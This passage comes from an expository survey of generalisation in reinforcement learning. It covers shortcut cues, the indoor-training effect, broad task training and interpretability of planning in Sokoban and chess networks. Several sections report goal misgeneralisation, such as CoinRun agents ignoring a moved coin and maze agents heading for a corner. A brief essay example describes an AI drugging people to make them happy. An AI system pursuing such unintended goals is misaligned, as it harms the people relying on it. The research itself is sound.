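In a second follow-up, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss for the same kind of agent. PPO agents playing from the screen lost only 7 percent of their performance on ten HackAtari variations. Most of these variations were not in the 2025 paper's human comparison, and the agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million. Derstroff and colleagues also measured performance from the lowest possible score rather than from random play.

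Like the 2025 paper, they use the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This can also hide severe failures. If an agent keeps all of its performance in eight games and loses all of it in two, the ordinary average is 80 percent, but the interquartile mean is 100 percent.

The PPO agents were far from robust in general. When Derstroff and colleagues trimmed part of the empty border, which shifted the whole game slightly on the screen, the agents' performance fell by 88 percent. The researchers compared these agents with others that received a list of objects and their positions. Some of the others used a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and the rest used a simpler network. Each kind trained with one of two ways of describing position.

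| Agent | Loss on ten HackAtari variations (percent) | Loss when the picture moves (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO playing from the screen | 7 | 88 |
| Transformer, positions on the screen | 30 | 50 |
| Transformer, positions relative to the player | 4 | about 1 |
| Simpler network, positions on the screen | 62 | 44 |
| Simpler network, positions relative to the player | 7 | 5 |

In the game Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons from several rows. With positions on the screen, a cauldron just to the player's right is a different input in every row, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each. With relative positions, the agent receives

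relative position = (position of cauldron) − (position of player)

If the whole picture moves by an amount b, this becomes

(cauldron + b) − (player + b) = cauldron − player

The agent's input is exactly the same as before, so its behaviour can't change. The small losses in the table come from chance variation between episodes.

These agents' designers built into the input the fact that only relative position matters, rather than leaving the agents to discover it from reward. With that input, the same game and reward produced policies that held up much better. The other agents' fragility therefore means that several policies earned equal reward in training, and that the form of the input helped determine which one an agent learned. It doesn't mean that reward training can't produce a transferable policy.

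Removing one irrelevant fact from the input isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, a transformer agent had to catch a moving target in a square arena while ignoring five distractors. In 500 steps, it made 22.4 catches when positions were given relative to the agent, 1.8 when they were given as arena coordinates, and only 1.4 when they were given relative to a fixed landmark, even though moving the whole scene changes neither of the relative inputs. The successful agent made as many catches with ten distractors as with the five it had trained on.

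### Better practice without the noise

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases in which training should not resemble the test as closely as possible, although the results so far suggest that it should. They take the name from tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes better indoors than outside in the wind, even if the match will be outside.

They wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and calculated the probability of every possible next state after every move. They then added random noise to these probabilities. If p is the original probability of a next state, N is the number of states and δ is the noise for that next state, the new probability is

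p′ = (N × p + δ) / (N + sum of the noise over all next states)

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, and the factor N keeps the noise from outweighing the ordinary rules in a large game. In the noisy game, a ghost can occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach.

Bono and colleagues compared two agents in the noisy game, one trained in that game and the other trained in the original game without noise. The agent trained without noise did better in many of the 60 versions of the three games. The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport. Each result was an average over 500 agents, so luck in individual training runs is an unlikely explanation.

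The agent trained in the quiet game did worse on one Pac-Man grid, where the two agents had tried very different combinations of situation and move during training. Where it did better, the two had usually explored much the same combinations. The relation was modest, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. An agent can apparently benefit from the clearer feedback in a quiet game as long as it also encounters the situations that will matter later.

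Differences in experimental design may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from CoinRun, where extra randomness in training improved performance. Cobbe and colleagues randomised the agent's moves and tested it on new levels, whereas Bono and colleagues randomised the game's response and tested both agents on a familiar layout. Random moves can take an agent to places it would otherwise miss, while random responses can make it harder to work out what a move does.

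The study also provides less evidence about shortcuts than its subject might suggest, because its main agents stored a separate value for every combination of situation and move in a table. They had no neural network that could pick out a convenient feature of the screen, such as the height of a paddle, and apply it everywhere. Bono and colleagues report some DQN results in a supplement but leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning. Their experiments do show that a change between training and test isn't harmful in itself, so researchers still have to explain any drop in performance.

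### Training on a vast range of games

If agents fail because they have seen only one game, training them on many should help. DeepMind took this approach with XLand, a three-dimensional world in which software generates a wide variety of games. TechTalks' *Is DeepMind’s new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (2021) reported that agents had learned to play many of these games without data from human players. It also described the results as a reminder of how far such systems were from general intelligence.

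In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained an agent, AdA, on a much larger space of tasks, where the rules for what happens when objects meet differ between tasks. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and can remember earlier ones. During training, an automatic procedure chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability.

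Once AdA was trained, the team froze its network weights and gave it tasks it had not seen before. It tried different actions, remembered the results and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all helped it adapt.

AdA behaves very differently from the Pong agent, and a version of the lever rooms shows why training like AdA's can produce such behaviour. Suppose each building has its own rule about which lever gives a point, and an agent gets five attempts in each building. No fixed choice works in every building, but an agent that tries one lever and switches if it gets nothing will earn at least four points out of five everywhere. This training rewards a method of finding out how each building works, whereas the original rooms rewarded any rule that happened to fit.

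That method assumes that exactly one lever gives a reward and will keep giving it. In a building where the agent has to pull both levers in the right order, switching after a failure may never help. The agent has learned something true of the whole family of buildings, but may fail outside it.

AdA's test tasks were new, but they came from the same kind of world as its training tasks. In this they resemble the unseen levels of CoinRun, but with new rules rather than new layouts. Success on them rules out a memorised solution for each task and shows that the agent can discover facts that differ between tasks. It doesn't show what AdA would do if a fact that was the same in every training task changed.

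A simple calculation shows why the number of tasks doesn't settle this. Suppose that following some cue gives the best result except in a fraction ε of training episodes, where it costs the agent c points. Then

average cost of following the cue = ε × c

If the software that generates the tasks never separates the cue from the goal, an agent loses no points by following the cue, even over a billion tasks. If the software separates them in 5 percent of episodes and each mistake loses 10 points, the agent loses an average of half a point per episode, so training can favour a policy that doesn't rely on the cue. A large number of levels makes memorising them one by one less effective, but it penalises a shortcut only if the levels vary the feature on which the shortcut depends.

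Experiments by Justesen and colleagues in 2018 support this account. They trained agents on computer-generated levels, and Cobbe and colleagues report that the agents' performance on levels designed by people varied greatly depending on which program had generated the training levels. Blüml and colleagues also doubt that variety like Procgen's prevents agents from learning the wrong rule.

After broad training, the same agent can therefore have learned transferable structure in one respect and still rely on a shortcut in another. As designers vary more features independently, fewer shortcuts work across the whole range, and a rule that tracks what matters may become the simplest one left. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about the extreme case, in which an agent that copes with every local intervention must have learned a causal model. No game generator varies everything, so in practice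 training pushes the agent to learn only about the features that the designers chose to vary.

Researchers could test this directly by training agents on versions of a game that vary every feature except one, then changing that one. Such experiments used to take a lot of computing time. Delfosse and colleagues have rebuilt Atari games in which an agent that plays from screen images can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Experimenters can vary the games' rules and appearance during training.

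## Experiments that separate the goal from a cue that accompanied it

In an altered game, an agent that stands still can earn the same low score as one that runs skilfully to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, separated these failures and gave the first demonstrations of deep reinforcement learning agents that kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal.

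In a *capability failure*, the agent stops acting sensibly. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails when the image contrast changes. The agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place shows goal misgeneralisation instead.

### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still crossed the level safely but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

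When the researchers then placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often, and raising that share helped further. An agent that misses the coin in 2 percent of episodes loses an average of 0.2 points per episode, so a loss of 2 percent of the possible return was enough to change what the agents pursued. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end picked up a moved coin more often than they would have bumped into an invisible one, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

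An agent that goes to the end of a level may have learned to keep going right or to go to the wall. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the return still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there, so the actor and the critic had picked up different cues from the same rewards.

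### Cheese, gems and keys

In a second game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right-hand corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This variation probably worked less well than the random coins because heading for the corner was still a good start in every training maze.

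Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, apparently preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape.

In the third game, the agent pursued a step towards the goal rather than a feature of it. Only opening chests brings reward, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

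Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of a route τ: that an agent was pursuing some goal R, or that a "device" was following some fixed rule d from observations to actions. With η for how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand,

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under a model of a goal-directed agent (p_agent) than under a model of a device without goals (p_device). In a small grid world, the probability that a route came from an agent was 0.9999 for efficient routes to the goal's old position and 0.07 for mostly random wandering. However, the researchers scripted these routes themselves, and the calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, so the diagnosis for trained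 game-players still depends on judging whether their behaviour looks goal-directed.

### A thousand agents and three colour channels

The preference for the yellow gem depended on details of the image. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks its image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. In a sample of levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The original agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

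They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 when moving at random, which made it easy to check whether an agent had kept its navigation skill.

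The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and both work equally well in training.

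| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are bright | Only the gem is bright |
| Green | Only the gem is bright | Both are bright |

An agent that detects objects by their brightness in the red channel will miss a green line and go to the gem, while one that uses the green channel will detect both objects and may then choose the line for its shape. An apparent preference for colour or shape can therefore result from an arbitrary choice of channel.

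This explanation only partly succeeds. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where it was visible in only one color channel. They expected no ambiguity, but when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which the researchers could not explain.

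Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A random sample of ten of these agents would have had about a 2 percent chance of including it. One agent's behaviour therefore shows that a training procedure can produce that behaviour, but not how often it does. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals and often made inexplicable choices.

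### Preferences that reflect training history

Brown and Young found a more regular pattern by comparing many training histories. Training on each goal object lasted 3 million steps in mazes of 8 × 8 squares. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 24 test objects combined four colours with six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal, and could be paired in 276 ways.

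Brown and Young scored each agent's preferences with the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B) / 400))

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76 percent chance of being preferred. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairings predicted its favourite in the rest with 89.73 percent accuracy, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could do this for an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

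Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence of any feature. Earlier research had found that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape, so the preference for shape may come from the network rather than from reward. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black. Not every agent favoured shape: one trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred other red objects to other diamonds. Together with the yellow gem result, these findings count against any general rule that agents follow shape or colour.

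Agents remained attracted to features of earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was still strongly attracted to blue objects and to diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier one also interfered with the later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

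### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It simulates an agent's training using ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, in place of the real network's 4.8 million parameters. In the simplest version, an object's value v is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent goes to the object rather than reaching nothing is

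p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training then adjusts the hidden numbers to increase

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term grows as the agent reaches its goal more reliably. The second is largest when p is 1/2, and it allows for real agents not being perfectly reliable. The slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv) × p × (1 − p), so training stops raising an object's value once v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's data gave a τ of about 0.7, so training stops raising v at about 1.4, where p is about 0.8.

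Suppose all the numbers start at 0 and the agent trains on a red diamond. The value has to rise to 1.4, so red and diamond get 0.7 each. The agent then trains on a red cross, which is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining 0.7.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
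| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The agent in the middle row still values diamonds, values red more than before, and values crosses half as much as an agent trained only on the red cross. It prefers its old goal, now worth 1.75, to its new one, worth 1.40. Training on the red cross ended once the cross was attractive enough, and nothing in that training made diamonds less attractive.

The full method lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. With the fitted settings and a start at 0, a red cross gets about two-thirds of its value from its shape, and a red diamond gets about 56 percent of its value from its colour. These proportions match the exceptions in the agents' behaviour.

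Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. Given only an agent's training history, the method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 79 percent of pairings, not counting episodes in which the agent reached neither. Elo scores are more accurate, but they require watching the agent choose. The method's error rose only slightly for agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance.

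A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method. This suggests that the earlier goal matters a good deal, while its place in the sequence usually matters little. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that changing the random seed alone can change an agent's preferences. The averages over many agents are therefore more trustworthy than any single case.

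### A cue that gives away the action

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a CartPole agent with extra numbers that gave away the best action. With a pole twice the usual length, the agent's average score fell from 460 to 23 when noise replaced the numbers. Scores fell by 95 to 97 percent across the three versions of the task.

The CartPole agent's failure was one of capability. It had relied on a cue for how to act, so it could not keep the pole up without that cue. By contrast, a CoinRun agent that relies on the wrong cue for where to go can still navigate there.

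CausalPPO, the method that hides those numbers from the agent, works only because the designers know which ones to hide.

### Methods that look for stable causes

Other methods try to find the unreliable cues themselves. They train an agent in several environments and favour features whose relation to reward is the same in all of them. For any two training environments e and e′, the agent's representation φ(s) should satisfy

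Pₑ(R | φ(s), a) = Pₑ′(R | φ(s), a)

da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe one way to apply this, which penalises the critic for using a feature that predicts returns well in one environment and badly in another.

Suppose the lamp in the lever rooms indicates the live lever correctly in 90 percent of rooms in one building and 60 percent in another, while the cable always indicates it correctly. The lamp violates the equation and the cable satisfies it, so the method should keep the cable. But if the lamp is correct in every room of both buildings, it also satisfies the equation, and the method cannot reject it. For the same reason, such a method could not help a CoinRun agent whose coin is at the end of every training level.

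These methods also require a lot of prior information or assumptions. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), which infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour, assumes separate sets of examples from several settings. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) assumes that a single observation identifies the underlying state and that the irrelevant features don't affect the expected reward. The assumption about observations doesn't hold in the Frozen T-Maze, because the right move at a given location depends on a signal the agent saw earlier.

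Wang, Zhao and colleagues say in *DSAP* that existing causal methods often struggle when the goal object or the task changes considerably. Their method learns a causal graph of how actions and objects affect one another. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a ball after practising with a cube, wipe a table that had more friction, and stack blocks of new shapes and colours with an immovable block nearby.

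| Success rate (percent) | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, an ordinary method | 24 | 22 | 26 |
| ICIL, which looks for invariant features | 76 | 65 | 58 |
| ICIN, which needs the true causal graph | 90 | 78 | 62 |
| DSAP | 95 | 97 | 90 |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77 | 76 | 81 |

DSAP did best, but it requires a state already divided into separate factors, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. SAC's low scores are weak evidence that it learned false cues, because it struggled in general with these tasks, where rewards are rare. In the last row, DSAP with a wrong graph still did better than ICIL on all three tests and better than ICIN at stacking, so part of its advantage must come from something other than knowing the right causes.

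Agents also still struggle with large changes in appearance. da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car from clean images, using a method meant to separate content from visual style. They then added heavy colour changes, background patterns and camera shake. The agent scored −43 at first and −13 after 10,000 steps of further training. They report this as a 69 percent gain, but a negative score still means very poor driving.

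### Choosing levels that expose the mistake

A different approach changes which levels the agent practises on. Ordinary training maximises the average return, and a mistake that loses reward in one level out of 10,000 has almost no effect on that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that minimises the agent's worst-case expected regret. If the agent runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, those rare mazes have high regret, and a program that searches for high-regret levels will give the agent more of them.

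The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately achieves the minimax objective. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the wrong goal, while agents trained with current regret-based methods were more robust. Those methods did not always find a minimax policy, so the guarantee did not always apply.

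Unlike CausalPPO, this method doesn't require designers to say which cue is misleading, but it still needs a level generator that can separate the cue from the goal.

### The wrong lesson, or an incomplete one

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents CoinRun as a case where the designers specified the goal correctly, because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* also argues that an agent can acquire an undesired goal even when the specification is correct. The agent therefore seems to have learned the wrong thing.

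An agent, however, learns from the rewards it receives, not from the reward function its designers wrote down. When the coin was always at the end, those rewards fit both getting the coin and reaching the end, so the agent's network and learning method determined which goal it learned. Moving 2 percent of the coins made the rewards differ between the two goals, and the agents then mostly learned the intended one, which supports this view.

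Agents sometimes fail to learn the better rule fully even when training favours it. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region, going to the cheese earned more than going to the corner, yet agents still relied partly on location. In the standard CartPole task, the agent with the extra numbers scored less in training than the agent without them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents pick up substitutes for the goal because these are simpler or offer more frequent feedback. Such agents need enough contrary experience to outweigh that bias, or a design without it.

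*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay on AI risk, objects to the term "misgeneralisation". It contrasts an AI that cares about making people happy, and later does so by drugging them, with an AI that pleased people in training only because of a balance of other goals, such as getting energy and memory. Saying that the second AI misgeneralised the goal of making people happy is misleading, because it never had that goal. The same may be true in CoinRun. If the agent had only ever learned to go right, it did not fail to generalise, because it went right in every new level and was still skilled at avoiding enemies and obstacles.

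Even "go right" only summarises behaviour. In the agent that passed through the end wall, the critic assigned its highest value to the wall but the actor went past it, so a single goal does not describe both parts of the network.

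## Evidence from inside trained networks

The theorems about capable agents show that an observer can reconstruct a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one. To find out whether it does, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose a game-playing network has 32 activations for each square of the board, written as a list g. A linear probe for the direction in which the agent will push a box off that square learns a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k. It then computes

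score of answer k = wₖ · g

by multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, and picks the answer with the highest score. If it is usually right on new positions, the activations contain the information.

A probe can read information from activations that have no effect on the network's output, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses. A probe may also learn a shortcut by detecting something that merely accompanies the fact in question, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

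In an *intervention*, researchers change the network's activations while it is running and record how its behaviour changes. If the network uses the information, adding wₖ to g should make it act as if the answer were k. Researchers can also set an activation to zero (*ablation*) or replace it with its value from a different input (*activation patching*).

An intervention can show that a network uses some information without showing what the information is about. In the lever rooms, the lamp is on in training exactly when the left lever is live. A probe for "the left lever is live" would therefore score perfectly even if the network registered only the lamp. Adding the probe's weights would make the agent pull left, which would show that the agent uses the information, but the researchers would have mislabeled it. They could discover the mistake by repeating the measurement in rooms where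 the lamp doesn't match the state of the left lever.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC, which learned the game from reward and had no built-in model of it. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

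Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would represent two facts about each square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both facts far better from the agent's activations than from the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

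These routes grew while the network ran. Some extended forward from a box and others backward from a target, and often several grew at once. In some levels the network started with the obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions better.

They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To change the agent's route, they added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with random weights of similar size for comparison.

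| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random weights diverted the agent about 30 percent of the time, so some of the success in the first row may come simply from disturbing the network along the short route. Such disturbance can't explain much of the result for boxes in layer 3, because random weights hardly ever worked there.

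### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network trained on Sokoban. They could read the plan without a probe. A *channel* holds one activation for every square of the board, and many of the network's 96 channels stand for a direction of movement. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means the network will push a box down from there.

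The network first marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, favoring straight paths. Walls produce negative values, and the same weights pass these back along the path, which erases it and lets another route grow. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive, the network kept a route through the wall.

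These weights encode part of the game's dynamics, which is that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right unless something is in the way. The agent learned this from reward, but the design of its network helped. The network applies the same weights at every square, so anything it learns about pushing boxes in one place applies everywhere else.

To check that the agent relied on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the network had stored in them from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing its planned path. Editing the channels directly worked in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent when they used a probe from earlier work. They attribute the difference to the probe having given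 weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so the mechanism was not specific to one training run. They studied only the DRC design, and other designs may learn something different. However, Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man.

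### Larger boards and a cue inside the plan

Bush and colleagues show the agent forming sensible routes in levels unlike any it had trained on, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared and disappeared. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often the agent forms such routes in unfamiliar levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it had trained on. Its last stage can only process 10 × 10 boards, so they replaced that stage with a small classifier. The agent could then solve a zigzag level on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones. The signal representing the plan weakened as the plan got longer. If each extension kept 90 percent of the signal, for example, 43 percent would be left after 8 squares but only 4 percent after 30.

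Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve the zigzag on boards up to 25 × 25 squares, and another level at 40 × 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4.) Larger factors could make the plan chaotic. The network had therefore learned a general procedure for finding routes, but the strength of its weights suited only the distances it was trained on. Someone who saw only the failures on large boards could have concluded that the network had memorised small ones.

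The procedure also relies on a correlation. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes score higher, but the network keeps whichever route connects first instead of comparing their lengths. The first to connect is normally the shorter one, because routes grow one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues broke this correlation by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route. Relying on the correlation does little harm, since a network that builds its routes from scratch will usually finish the shorter one first.

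### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the search. The network has 15 layers, and each layer has separate activations for every square of the board.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles with a single winning line, and kept only those that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

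Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position and patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

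A probe could also identify the player's second move in 92 percent of the puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. These puzzles were chosen to favour look-ahead, so the results show that the network can look ahead but not how often it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that this behaviour varies greatly with the position.

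### Reward, self-play and game records

Leela's network provides weaker evidence that reward alone can produce planning than the Sokoban agents do. Jenner and colleagues explain that it learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version ran. Those searches came from self-play rather than human games, but they already looked ahead. The network may have learned to compress what the search did, whereas the Sokoban agents had no planner to imitate.

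Networks can also acquire structure without reward. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves from records of Othello games. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes can recover the state of the board from the network's activations, and editing these activations shifts its predictions towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a similar finding for Chess-GPT, which was trained only on lists of chess moves.

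*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two networks trained explicitly to predict what happens next in Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could read the state of the game from the networks' activations, and interventions confirmed that the networks used this information. Finding a representation of the game inside a network therefore does not show that reward produced it. The Sokoban result is more distinctive because the agent was not trained to predict anything about the board.

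### When caution overrides the look-ahead

A network that contains a good algorithm can still give the wrong answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different move at the final layer.

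Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Future moves influenced the network's output much as they did in the puzzles it solved, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. But 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safety than its earlier ones.

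When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations in a direction that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Leela's own search, run on these positions, would have put 93 percent of the weight on the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the failures. The positions had probably never come up in training, where cautious play usually went with winning. The network therefore contained both a computation that found the right move and a tendency toward cautious play that worked in most games.

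The edit probably did more than restore the forgotten answers, since it also let the network solve 34 percent of the ordinary puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so almost any change that makes the network play more aggressively may help. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the same weakness in a newer Leela network. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. By suppressing individual features of the network's computation, the researchers traced the error to too much weight on defending around one pawn. This is a single case study, but it fits the larger pattern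 that Sandmann and colleagues found.

### Cheese and corner

Training with reward can also leave a network with more than one goal. Networks that learned to steer a mouse to cheese near the top right-hand corner of a maze showed goal misgeneralisation when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares nearest that corner.

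In tests on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, the mouse reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was short, even after controlling for path length. The layout therefore partly predicted the mouse's choice, and the mouse was not simply heading for the corner.

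Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in other mazes. The copied activations changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. This means the channels mostly carry the cheese's location but also something else. Raising just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage could often send the mouse to a place with no cheese. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

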